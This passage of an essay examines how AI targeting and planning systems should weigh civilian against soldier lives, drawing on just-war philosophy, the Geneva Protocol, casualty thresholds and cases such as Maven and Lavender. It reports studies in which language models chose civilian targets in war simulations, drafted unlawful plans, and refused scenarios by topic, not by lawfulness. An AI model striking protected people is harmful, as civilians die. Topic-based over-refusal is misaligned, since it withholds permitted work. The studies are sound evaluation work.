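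Even when it is permissible to kill an enemy, there are limits on how one may do it. In *War and Massacre* (1972), Nagel argues that hostile treatment of a person must respond to something about that person. A soldier fighting hand to hand could tell his enemy that only one of them can survive. Nobody could give the victims of Hiroshima a comparable justification, because they were killed to put pressure on their government. Nagel also thinks fighting should aim to stop the enemy as a soldier, so he objects to weapons designed to maim or disfigure and to attacks on medics, who treat the wounded as human beings. He accepts that in extreme cases every available course may be wrong, but he thinks the prohibitions are still just as binding.

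Nagel's requirement makes evidence about each individual important for a targeting system. Suppose a system nominates a man as a target because his phone calls resemble those of known fighters. An attack on him would be a response to something he does if he is a fighter, but to facts about others if he is a bakery courier who happens to call the same people. The resemblance may be a reason to look at him more closely, but it would not make an attack on him appropriate.

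In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant forbids states at war to commit acts that would make mutual trust impossible in a future peace. His examples are using assassins and poisoners, breaking the terms of a surrender and inciting treason in the enemy state. He argues that without some remaining trust in the enemy's word, the two sides could never make peace, and the war would become one of extermination.

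This rule serves the principal's long-term interests as well as the adversary's, but a system scored only on the current operation would not account for the long-term benefit. It might, for instance, imitate an enemy commander's voice to offer a false truce, which could win a battle but ruin the principal's chance of a real truce a month later. Increasing *w* would not reliably prevent this, because the damage may be too remote for the system to predict, whereas a ban on false truces does not depend on that prediction.

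### Enemy civilians and one's own soldiers

In 2005, Asa Kasher, a philosopher who advised the Israeli military's College of National Defense, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli major general, published a doctrine for fighting terrorists who operate among civilians. They describe a soldier as "a citizen in uniform" whose life the state may risk only for a compelling reason. Where the state has effective control of the territory, they put the safety of uninvolved civilians, whatever their nationality, before that of its soldiers. Where it lacks that control, as they say is the case in Gaza, its soldiers' safety comes first, though the army must still warn civilians and keep harm to them proportionate.

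The doctrine drew wide attention after Israel's invasion of Gaza in 2008–2009. *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* (McMahan, 2010) reports that more than 1,000 Palestinians died, and that most observers agree the majority were civilians. Ten Israeli soldiers died, four of them from their own side's fire.

Avishai Margalit and Walzer replied that an army should fight among enemy civilians "with the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants". *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* criticises this guideline and describes the example they use to defend it. In their example, Hezbollah has seized Manara, a kibbutz in northern Israel, and the Israeli army must retake it. Margalit and Walzer hold that Israel may accept no more risk to foreign civilians there than it would accept if they were Israelis.

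In a 2009 exchange with Margalit and Walzer in The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin accept that soldiers must take on some burdens to reduce harm to civilians, but deny that these have to include danger to themselves. They point to leaflets, nonlethal warning fire and more than 150,000 warning phone calls in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer answer that some people always stay behind because they are old or ill, are caring for someone, or have nowhere to go. An army therefore has to find out who is still there, which usually puts soldiers at risk. They also reject the appeal to effective control, since an army that already controlled a place would not need to attack it. They accept that a state has special duties to protect its own citizens, and may send soldiers on a dangerous rescue mission for them that it would not order for foreigners. But they think that once its soldiers attack,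 the citizenship of the civilians in the way is irrelevant.

Walzer later wrote that soldiers should accept "some risk" to reduce civilian deaths, if this does not endanger the mission. Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, object that this is too vague to guide an army. If every soldier or commander chose a different level of risk, operations would be hard to coordinate, and a conscript who asks why the state is risking his life deserves a clear answer. This is a good objection to leaving the matter to individuals, and it applies equally to a planning system that has to compare two options. But their distinction between "justified" and "excessive" risk does not provide a number either.

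McMahan agrees with Margalit and Walzer's conclusion but offers different reasons. A state's duty to its soldiers cannot give them a right to harm outsiders. If McMahan's mother sent him on a dangerous errand and told him to protect himself even at the expense of bystanders, her duty to him would not make it permissible for him to harm them. Soldiers also have a professional duty to take risks, as firefighters and police officers do. Most importantly, firing into an occupied building kills civilians, whereas holding fire may allow the enemy to kill soldiers. McMahan thinks killing is generally harder to justify than letting someone die, even when the killing is a side effect.

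Hurka gives more room to national loyalty. He argues that a father may save his daughter from an attacker by throwing a grenade that will also kill a bystander, and perhaps more than one. Similarly, a government may give its own civilians somewhat more weight than enemy civilians. When it weighs its soldiers against enemy civilians, the soldiers' citizenship counts in their favour, but they have taken on risks that civilians have not. Hurka cannot find a common measure for these two considerations but treats them as roughly equal, so one soldier's life counts about as much as one enemy civilian's.

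In *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* (2013), Seth Lazar argues that associative duties, the special obligations people owe to those close to them, can sometimes override the rights of those whom soldiers must kill to win a war, although these duties do not license intentional attacks on civilians. Any such reason for an AI system to favor its own side would have to come from the duties of the people it serves, and those duties vary in strength. Soldiers in the same unit may owe each other a great deal, while a minister who has never met them has only the looser ties of citizenship.

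### Choosing between an air strike and a ground raid

A planning system will often have to compare these risks directly. Suppose it has two ways to destroy a rocket crew in an apartment block, both equally likely to succeed. An air strike would kill an average of 0.1 soldiers on the system's side and 4 civilians, while a ground raid would kill an average of 1.5 soldiers and 0.5 civilians. An average of 0.1 could mean a one-in-ten chance of losing one soldier.

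If the death of a soldier on the attacking side counts as 1 and the death of a civilian counts as *c*, the strike's expected harm is 0.1 + 4*c* and the raid's is 1.5 + 0.5*c*. The strike is better only if *c* is below 0.4.

| Weight of a civilian (*c*) | Cost of the strike | Cost of the raid | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | Strike |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | Equal |
| 1 | 4.1 | 2.0 | Raid |
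| 2 | 8.1 | 2.5 | Raid |

Choosing the strike over the raid saves 1.4 soldiers but kills 3.5 more civilians, or 2.5 for each soldier saved. Hurka would accept this kind of calculation and set *c* at about 1, so he would choose the raid. He holds that it is wrong to kill significantly more civilians than the number of soldiers saved.

Kasher and Yadlin rank the safety of soldiers and civilians instead of setting an exchange rate between them. In territory outside the state's effective control, and after adequate warnings, they favour the strike. Where the state has control, they favour the raid. The ranking alone would justify the strike even if it killed 400 civilians, so they rely heavily on a separate requirement of proportionality. Because they count reduced danger to soldiers as part of a strike's military advantage, they too must eventually weigh soldiers against civilians.

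Margalit and Walzer would reject any value of *c* that depended on nationality. They would ask the commander to imagine the apartments full of fellow citizens. Most commanders would then probably choose the raid, and on this view they must choose it for foreigners too. But the guideline allows the strike if the army would accept those odds for its own people. It is also unclear whether 1.5 expected deaths is more than the "some risk" that Walzer asks of soldiers.

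McMahan would object to adding the deaths together as if they were of the same kind, because the strike itself kills the civilians, while the enemy kills most of the soldiers lost in the raid. Setting *c* above 1 could represent this difference, and would favour the raid even more strongly. But he would first need to know what the war is for, because if its cause is unjust, he would reject both options, whatever the value of *c*.

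For McMahan, it also matters whether the civilians stand to benefit from the attack. He imagines a government that is about to kill 50 of 100 prisoners at random, and a rescue that would itself kill five of them. The rescue raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50% to 95%, so it is fairer to expose the prisoners to its dangers than to expose neutral bystanders. If the people in the apartment block were the ones the army was trying to save, *c* could be lower, but not close to zero, because the soldiers would still have a duty to take risks. McMahan therefore condemns the way NATO fought in Kosovo in 1999. Its pilots bombed from high altitude and suffered no casualties, but they killed many of the Albanian civilians they had come to protect.

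Lazar's argument could bring *c* below 1, but choosing the strike requires weighting each soldier more than 2.5 times as heavily as a civilian. Loyalty would have to justify that ratio in a decision about killing, where partiality has less force than in sharing out benefits.

The result also depends on the estimates. If the strike would kill 2 civilians instead of 4, it is better whenever *c* is below about 0.93. Bad information about who is in a building can therefore determine the outcome, as it apparently did at Minab. The sum also shows only which attack is better, and proportionality may forbid both if the rocket crew poses little threat.

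### How Americans make the trade

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how the American public makes such choices. In July 2015, they gave a sample of Americans a fictional news story about a war with Iran. In the story, Iran has attacked a US aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 military personnel, and an American invasion has stalled. The United States can march on Tehran, which is expected to kill 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad. The researchers randomly varied the details each participant read.

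About 56% preferred to use the bomb when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48% when it would kill 2 million. In both versions, nearly 60% said they would approve if the president ordered the attack. In another version, conventional bombing would kill 100,000 civilians, and about two thirds preferred it to the invasion.

If participants considered only the number of deaths, those who preferred the bomb counted an Iranian civilian as less than 0.2 of an American soldier in the 100,000 version and less than 0.01 in the 2 million version. These figures are only a rough guide, because participants may also have cared about ending the war quickly or punishing Iran. Unlike the strike on the apartment block, the bombing also aims at civilians, so people who preferred the attack on Mashhad were setting aside the principle of distinction as well as giving foreigners a low weight.

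These results can help a designer predict what some principals will ask for, but they do not show that *c* should be 0.2. The participants belonged to one side and did not include the people of Mashhad. A survey of Iranians might show the same partiality in reverse, and the two sets of answers could not both be right about the value of an Iranian civilian's life. Participants also had no time to deliberate and did not have to justify their choice to anyone it would harm. Even a considered majority view could be wrong, as majorities have been about slavery.

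### One system for many states

A company that sells the same planning system to many states may have customers on both sides of a war. Usually, at most one side has a just cause. If McMahan is right, the system should give no help to a side without one. Hurka similarly argues that military advantage justifies civilian deaths only because of the good it leads to, so soldiers without a just cause can never satisfy the principle of proportionality. Rules that are the same for every customer will therefore permit some attacks that are wrong.

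Yet both philosophers think the law should, at least for now, treat the two sides alike. *Limiting the Killing in War* notes that McMahan wants a much smaller gap between the rules of war and ordinary morality than Walzer does, so that harm falls as far as possible on those who are liable to it. But McMahan recognises that soldiers with an unjust cause almost always believe it is just. If the rules gave the just side more freedom to harm civilians, both sides would use it. He therefore favours an absolute legal ban on intentional attacks on civilians, along with strict proportionality.

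Public opinion gives some support to this worry. In a 2019 article on the moral equality of combatants, Sagan and Valentino report that Americans judged soldiers in an unjust war more harshly than soldiers in a just one, even when both had fought the same way. Many also wanted more leniency for soldiers with a just cause who committed serious crimes than McMahan's theory would support.

The case for common rules is at least as strong for software. If a system allowed more civilian deaths whenever its customer's cause was just, every customer would claim a just cause. The system would have little chance of discovering during an operation that the claim was false, because it would depend largely on that customer's intelligence and instructions. The same ban on targeting civilians and the same minimum value of *c* should therefore apply to all customers.

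Common rules will sometimes restrain a state that has an exceptionally good reason to go further. Hurka thinks that an army could justify more destruction in fighting Nazi Germany than in the Falklands War, because much more was at stake. A system that considers only the immediate military effect of each attack cannot make this distinction. Commanders in a state restrained this way could still act without the system, and they would have to take responsibility for doing so. If the system accepted each customer's account of what was at stake, it would allow aggressors more destruction as well.

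The company can still refuse to sell to an aggressor, or stop supporting the system when a customer starts an unjust war. It has more time to judge whether a war is just than a system has in the middle of an operation, and it can consult people outside the customer's chain of command. McMahan thinks an international court that could judge wars while they were going on would weaken the case for laws that treat both sides alike. Even then, he would not let the just side attack civilians, because he expects its soldiers would abuse the permission. He cites the British and American bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War.

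## Limits for military systems

A developer that wants the same limits for every customer can take most of them from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, because it binds both sides regardless of whose cause is just. The fullest statement of this law for wars between states is Additional Protocol I, formally the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977). Eight of its articles are directly relevant to the choices a targeting or planning system makes.

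### What the law fixes

Half of these articles protect enemy fighters. Article 35 bans weapons and methods that cause unnecessary suffering. Article 37 bans perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing enemies by winning their trust in a legal protection and then betraying it, as when soldiers pretend to surrender and then open fire. Camouflage, decoys and false information are still lawful. Article 40 bans denying quarter, which means ordering or threatening that there will be no survivors. Article 41 protects people who are held by the enemy, have clearly shown that they want to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or illness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

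The other half protect civilians. Article 48 requires armies to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 bans attacks on civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also bans any attack whose expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under article 52, a building or other object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. When in doubt about a school, a house or a place of worship, attackers must presume that it is civilian. Article 57 requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target and to choose the means that least endanger civilians. They must also call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian, and give warning where circumstances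 permit.

Defenders should also take feasible steps to keep military objects away from civilian ones, as the aid organisation Diakonia explains. But under article 51, attackers must still meet their own duties when defenders break these rules, so a system that follows the Protocol must include human shields in its count of civilian harm.

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. All three therefore fought the 2026 war without being bound by it as a treaty. Pakistan, India and Turkey have not joined it either.

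Customary law fills most of this gap. It consists of rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to, and it generally binds states that have not signed the matching treaty. In a 2005 study, the International Committee of the Red Cross found that the core of all these duties is customary, in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The United States accepts distinction and proportionality as binding but has disputed parts of that study. It has also ratified the Hague Convention of 1907, whose regulations ban refusing quarter and killing or wounding by treachery but do not mention capture by treachery. The United States also differed on the presumption in favour of schools and houses until July 2023, when the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.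 A developer with customers in many states can avoid these differences by adopting the stricter version of each rule everywhere.

### Which duties a program can enforce

Some of these duties are easy to write as prohibitions, others require judgement that no list of forbidden acts can replace, and most involve both.

| Duty | What a program can block | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No unnecessary suffering (35) | Weapons on a banned list, such as blinding lasers | Whether a lawful weapon is needlessly cruel in this use |
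| No perfidy (37) | Plans that rely on a false surrender or truce | Whether a new kind of deception abuses a legal protection |
| Quarter (40) | Orders to leave no survivors | Whether a plan gives the enemy any real chance to surrender |
| Persons out of combat (41) | Attacks on people it has recorded as captured, wounded or surrendering | Whether a figure on a blurred video is surrendering |
| Distinction (48, 51, 52) | Attacks on listed schools, or on anything nobody has identified as military | Whether a person or building has changed status |
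| Proportionality (51, 57) | Attacks with no estimate of civilian harm | Whether the harm is "excessive" |
| Precautions (57) | Attacks based on unverified or out-of-date records | What further checks are feasible |

Even the prohibitions depend on information that may be wrong. A program can refuse every attack on a school only if it has data showing which buildings are schools. Objects with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations, are a particular problem. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, notes that the law has no intermediate category for them. At a given moment, a bridge either meets the test for a military objective or is a civilian object. Even if it meets the test, the attacker must still consider the people crossing it.

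A software block on strikes can be stricter than the law. A hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to attack the enemy and ignore a warning to stop, so a program that never allows a strike on a hospital will sometimes forbid a lawful one. That is acceptable because the rule is easy to test, provided the system refers the case to a commander instead of deciding it alone. The legal duty is the commander's in any case. As Drinkall points out, humanitarian law addresses only human beings, so a commander cannot fulfil that duty by installing software.

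"Excessive" is the hardest word to code, because the law sets no ratio between military advantage and civilian lives. For *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three experts in military law break the principle of proportionality down into a checklist based on earlier cases. They asked five language models to judge whether plans for 27 scenarios were lawful. The models agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time on average when they used the experts' checklist, compared with 71.1% when they relied on their own legal judgement. They also wrongly judged fewer lawful plans to be unlawful. This suggests that a checklist can make judgements of proportionality more consistent. It doesn't show that the experts set the right threshold for excessive harm, because accuracy was measured against their opinion.

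### The non-combatant casualty value

The US military has sometimes used the number of civilian deaths that planners expect from a strike, called its non-combatant casualty value, to decide who must approve the strike. The rules of engagement, which are orders about when troops may use force, set a threshold for this number. Strikes above it needed approval from higher up, in some cases from the secretary of defense or the president. Drinkall cites the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, who worked from leaked documents and testimony, for thresholds of 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. The threshold is not a legal limit, and a strike below it can still be disproportionate.

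A threshold nevertheless implies a weight if commanders approve every useful strike that falls within it. Let *c* again be the weight of a civilian's death when the death of a soldier on the attacking side counts as 1. Suppose that destroying a mortar would save three soldiers and that the threshold is 30. A commander who accepts 30 civilian deaths to destroy it treats them as no worse than three soldiers' deaths, so *c* is at most 3/30, or 0.1. For a command post whose destruction would save 15 soldiers, the same threshold implies a *c* of at most 0.5. A single threshold for all targets therefore lets commanders give civilians the least weight when a strike would save the fewest soldiers. To keep *c* at 1, the threshold would have to be 3 for the mortar and 15 for the command post.

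The number has other weaknesses as a limit:

- It is an average. A strike with a one-in-ten chance of killing 290 people has an expected toll of 29 and passes a threshold of 30.
- Planners can split an operation. An attack expected to kill 40 people fails, but two attacks expected to kill 20 each both pass.
- It applies to each strike separately, so the total rises with the number of strikes. This matters more when software makes strikes quick to plan.
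- It counts only the people whom the system classes as civilians.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's army had made such a number a standing permission in Gaza, accepting 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas fighter that a system called Lavender had marked, and more than 100 for a senior commander. Lavender used machine learning to rate residents by how likely they were to be militants. Abraham's sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said about 10% of its identifications were wrong. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said it assessed each strike individually. If the sources are right, one strike in ten on these targets had no military benefit, and no positive value of *c* could have justified the deaths it caused.

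A designer who uses a casualty threshold should tie it to the value of the target, add a cap on the worst plausible outcome, and keep a running total of casualties for the whole operation. Even below the threshold, the system should look for a less harmful way to achieve the same result.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known early attempt to build the law of war into a machine was the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, developed between about 2006 and 2009 with US Army funding. Hopes for robot soldiers were high at the time. *Warfare* (2026) quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command as saying of robots in 2005, "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid." Arkin similarly argued that a machine with no fear or anger might commit fewer crimes than human soldiers.

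The governor was a separate component between the robot's planner and its weapons. When the planner proposed to fire, the governor first compared the situation with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war, and any match stopped the attack. It then blocked the attack unless the robot's orders required force against that target. If both tests allowed the attack, it searched the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that would achieve the aim with acceptable harm to civilians. In one simulation, based on a real incident in Afghanistan, the governor blocked an attack on Taliban fighters because they had gathered in a cemetery.

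Arkin's prototype applied rules to statements such as "the target is in a cemetery", but it relied on other components for the hardest part of the problem, which was determining whether those statements were true. It also needed people to supply each target's military value in advance. Today's language models can read reports and images that Arkin's rules could not have handled, but they have no fixed list of prohibitions unless someone adds one. It is still useful to separate the part that plans from the part that can veto, as Arkin did, because a designer can test a small, fixed veto much more thoroughly than a large model.

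### Tests of language models against the law of war

Language models usually refuse openly criminal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment that gave eight models 322 prompts asking for violations of humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused more than 98%.

Drinkall's study is less reassuring about the same model. In October 2025, Drinkall reported 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Each model played ten runs in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. In each run, copies of one model controlled six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country chose up to three of 30 possible actions, ranging from diplomacy to missile strikes. Five were strikes on military targets, five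 on dual-use targets such as ports and railway stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target a fixed number of expected deaths, which was the average toll of three real attacks on similar places. A bridge counted as 5, a railway station as 30, a hospital as 210 and a residential city as 221. The study then computed four measures for each model:

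- **Civilian target rate:** the number of strikes on civilian targets, divided by the number of runs.
- **Dual-use target rate:** the same calculation for dual-use targets.
- **Mean simulated casualty value:** the expected deaths from all dual-use and civilian strikes, divided by the number of those strikes.
- **Maximum simulated casualty value:** the expected deaths from the most harmful such strike in each run, averaged over the runs.

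| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Mean casualty value, turns 1–4 | Mean casualty value, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

A model that refuses to help a user target civilians may still pick a civilian target from a menu when it is trying to win. Llama was significantly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini to strike civilians at least once in a run, while the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini could be due to chance. The region made little difference to civilian strikes. Across all three models, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

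Six countries making three choices in each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices per run, so even Llama chose a civilian target less than 2% of the time. Half of the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall accepts may have encouraged aggression, and there was no human group for comparison. The mean casualty value can fall even as a model does more harm. A model that hits one hospital and one bridge scores 107.5, but if it then hits eight more bridges, its score falls to 25.5. None of the measures takes account of military advantage, so they cannot show whether an attack on a port was proportionate. They also cannot show whether the models' standards slipped as the war went on or the later targets had more military value. The three models are also out of date.

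Li and colleagues tested newer models in January and February 2026. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to draft a plan of action for each. Three language models then marked the plans against the legal experts' checklists.

| Model | Scenarios it refused | Legal constraints it identified | Lawful decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
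| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, a small model | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27% and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. The large commercial models mostly erred on difficult questions of proportionality, while small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Models that identified more of the legal constraints also broke fewer of them, so Li and colleagues think that most violations come from overlooking a rule. Consistent with this explanation, when five of the models reasoned step by step before answering, their rate of lawful decisions rose by 3.8 percentage points on average. The researchers suggest telling a model to list three critical legal constraints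 before making a recommendation. This is easy to do, but a gain of that size still leaves many violations.

Refusals were a poor guide to lawfulness. The commercial models all refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, where the violence was just as severe. A designer who counted refusals as a sign of safety would be measuring sensitivity to certain topics and rewarding over-refusal.

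Compressing a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to fit on a portable computer made it much less lawful, and its score fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. When the researchers removed much of the information from a scenario, models seldom became more cautious. If a report no longer mentioned nearby civilians but still gave troop numbers, the models often just compared those numbers. A planning system should therefore stop and ask when information about civilians is missing, because a model may otherwise proceed as if no civilians were present.

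One weakness of the study is that the three models that marked the plans were also among the nine being tested, although the checklists limited their discretion. Newer models have since replaced the strongest of the nine. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) offers another test, with 519 questions drawn from US military rules on the law of war, the use of force and ethics. Neither test involves a real operation, in which the facts arrive gradually and some are wrong.

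### How armed forces use language models

Public records show that military AI has moved quickly from trials to operations. Drinkall lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's model that Scale AI adapted in November 2024 for planning and for analysing adversaries, and Thunderforge, a Pentagon project of March 2025 in which AI agents draft plans and test them in simulated wars. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon contracted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop agents for military work. In March 2026, it made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", which gives the platform long-term status. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

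*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The role of Claude, the language model inside Maven, is harder to establish. Some accounts say it ranked targets, while others give it no part in choosing them. The New York Times (2026) takes a middle position, reporting that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. A point of interest can become a target, so limits that apply only to the final target list would come too late to influence what goes on it.

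### Wrong classification

Computer vision can detect a vehicle without identifying the people inside. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and has never released the results of its second review.

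If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was treating it as hostile. A system can make this error less likely by storing "vehicle detected" and "enemy fighters identified" as separate facts, each with its own evidence, and by not nominating a target based only on the first.

At the school in Minab, the records system failed in the opposite way, because it kept a classification that had once been correct. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a likelier cause than new technology, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the first inquiry pointed to a mistake in the intelligence. According to The Decoder, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but no one saw the note because the military's systems did not share information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame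 for deadly Iran school strike* adds that public information showed a school there and newer satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance.

The system's design can be at fault even when people are also to blame. A tool that ranks 1,000 targets from a faulty database will spread the faults faster than a team that works through 20 targets a day, even if every calculation is correct. The record for Minab was about ten years out of date, so even a lenient rule, such as refusing any target that nobody has checked in the past two years, would have flagged it.

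In September 2026, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack in two strikes on the same day, at Minab and Lamerd. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts thought the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile. The finding is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it. The Pentagon had not released its own investigation. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that commanders had put off ordering a standard review of the intelligence for months. Without that review, nobody can say with confidence which safeguard failed first.

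### Limits that loosen under pressure

Some of the safeguards at Minab apparently worked until people overrode them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account, in which three sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again. Officials ignored them for "expediency". A warning is easy to dismiss when there are hundreds of targets to get through. The platform could instead block a target until someone attaches a recent image or a named senior officer accepts responsibility in writing. Overriding the safeguard would then take longer than complying with it.

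Governments can also loosen limits openly. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises figures that Shabibi and the monitoring group Airwars published on US strikes in Somalia. Airwars recorded 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after. Most of the increase in deaths came from the greater number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

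These figures do not show that Maven caused the extra deaths. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed an earlier requirement of near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. But the figures count against the claim that better detection protects civilians whatever the rules are. An army can use greater accuracy to kill fewer civilians or to attack more often, depending partly on the limits it operates under.

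Existing tests provide little evidence of how models themselves behave under time pressure. Li and colleagues tested whether small models could answer within five seconds, which they almost never did, but not whether a shorter deadline led to more violations. The rise in Drinkall's casualty values is suggestive, but the course of the simulated war could have caused it. Until someone tests this directly, it is safer to keep prohibitions outside the model, in a component that applies the same rule throughout a war.

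### Human approval

Current policy relies heavily on people to catch such errors. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't define those levels. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it mostly excludes software that only proposes targets to a person. Anthropic's refusal to license Claude without restrictions, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon, was partly about the same gap.

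International rules are further off. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed the principle of human responsibility. After 13 years of discussion, they agreed on November 21, 2026, to start developing rules on autonomous weapons (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

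Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, insisted that humans had approved the Minab strike, according to Particle News. If so, their approval did not protect the pupils. Semafor explains that reviewers who had only the outdated information, and no comparison of old and new images, had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Drinkall also describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it, which gets worse when people are busy and the stakes are high. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that targeting may now move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

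How carefully targets are checked depends partly on staffing. Abraham's sources said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one person could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 42 people. An army with the resources for 1,000 strikes in a day can also provide 42 reviewers, though it may have to wait for them.

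More time helps only if reviewers have evidence that the system did not use. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong. Reviewers with fresh images and local sources might catch 40 of them, but reviewers who consult the same database as the software would catch almost none, however long they took. The designer should therefore make the system show the age of each record, the evidence against the target and the estimate of civilian harm before it accepts an approval. The system should also log how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a target. If they approve all 1,000, the commander has good reason to suspect that they are not checking properly.

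## Limits for AI in legal disputes

Lawyers work within a procedure that is supposed to protect both parties, unlike a targeting system, which needs limits of its own because no judge decides between the two sides during an attack. The usual defence of one-sided lawyers depends on this legal procedure. *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (Freedman, 1998) describes a system in which the parties present conflicting views of the facts and the law to an impartial and fairly passive arbiter for a decision. Each side has a strong motive to find evidence that helps it and to expose weaknesses in the other side's case, so the judge may hear more than a single neutral investigator would find. If so, an advocate who gives the opponent's interests no weight (*w* = 0) may serve justice better than one who keeps asking whether the opponent deserves to win.

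*Ethics for Adversaries* (Applbaum, 2000) separates several versions of the argument for one-sided advocacy. The strongest is that results are better when every advocate is one-sided than when all of them try to be fair. A more modest version is that if some advocates are one-sided, all should be, though it might be better still if none were. The weakest is that the adversarial system neutralises the harm one-sided advocates do. A tenant's AI system can rely on the modest version if the landlord already has a one-sided agent, but a landlord's system cannot if the tenant has nobody.

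### The lawyer as friend

In *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), the legal scholar Charles Fried gave a different defence of partisan lawyers, comparing a lawyer to a "special-purpose friend". He argued that people do not owe all their concern to justice and may give some of it to whomever they choose. A lawyer may therefore work hard for an unsavoury client, just as anyone may help a friend when strangers need the help more. Fried also thought that most people need someone on their side to use their legal rights, because the law is too complicated for them to manage alone.

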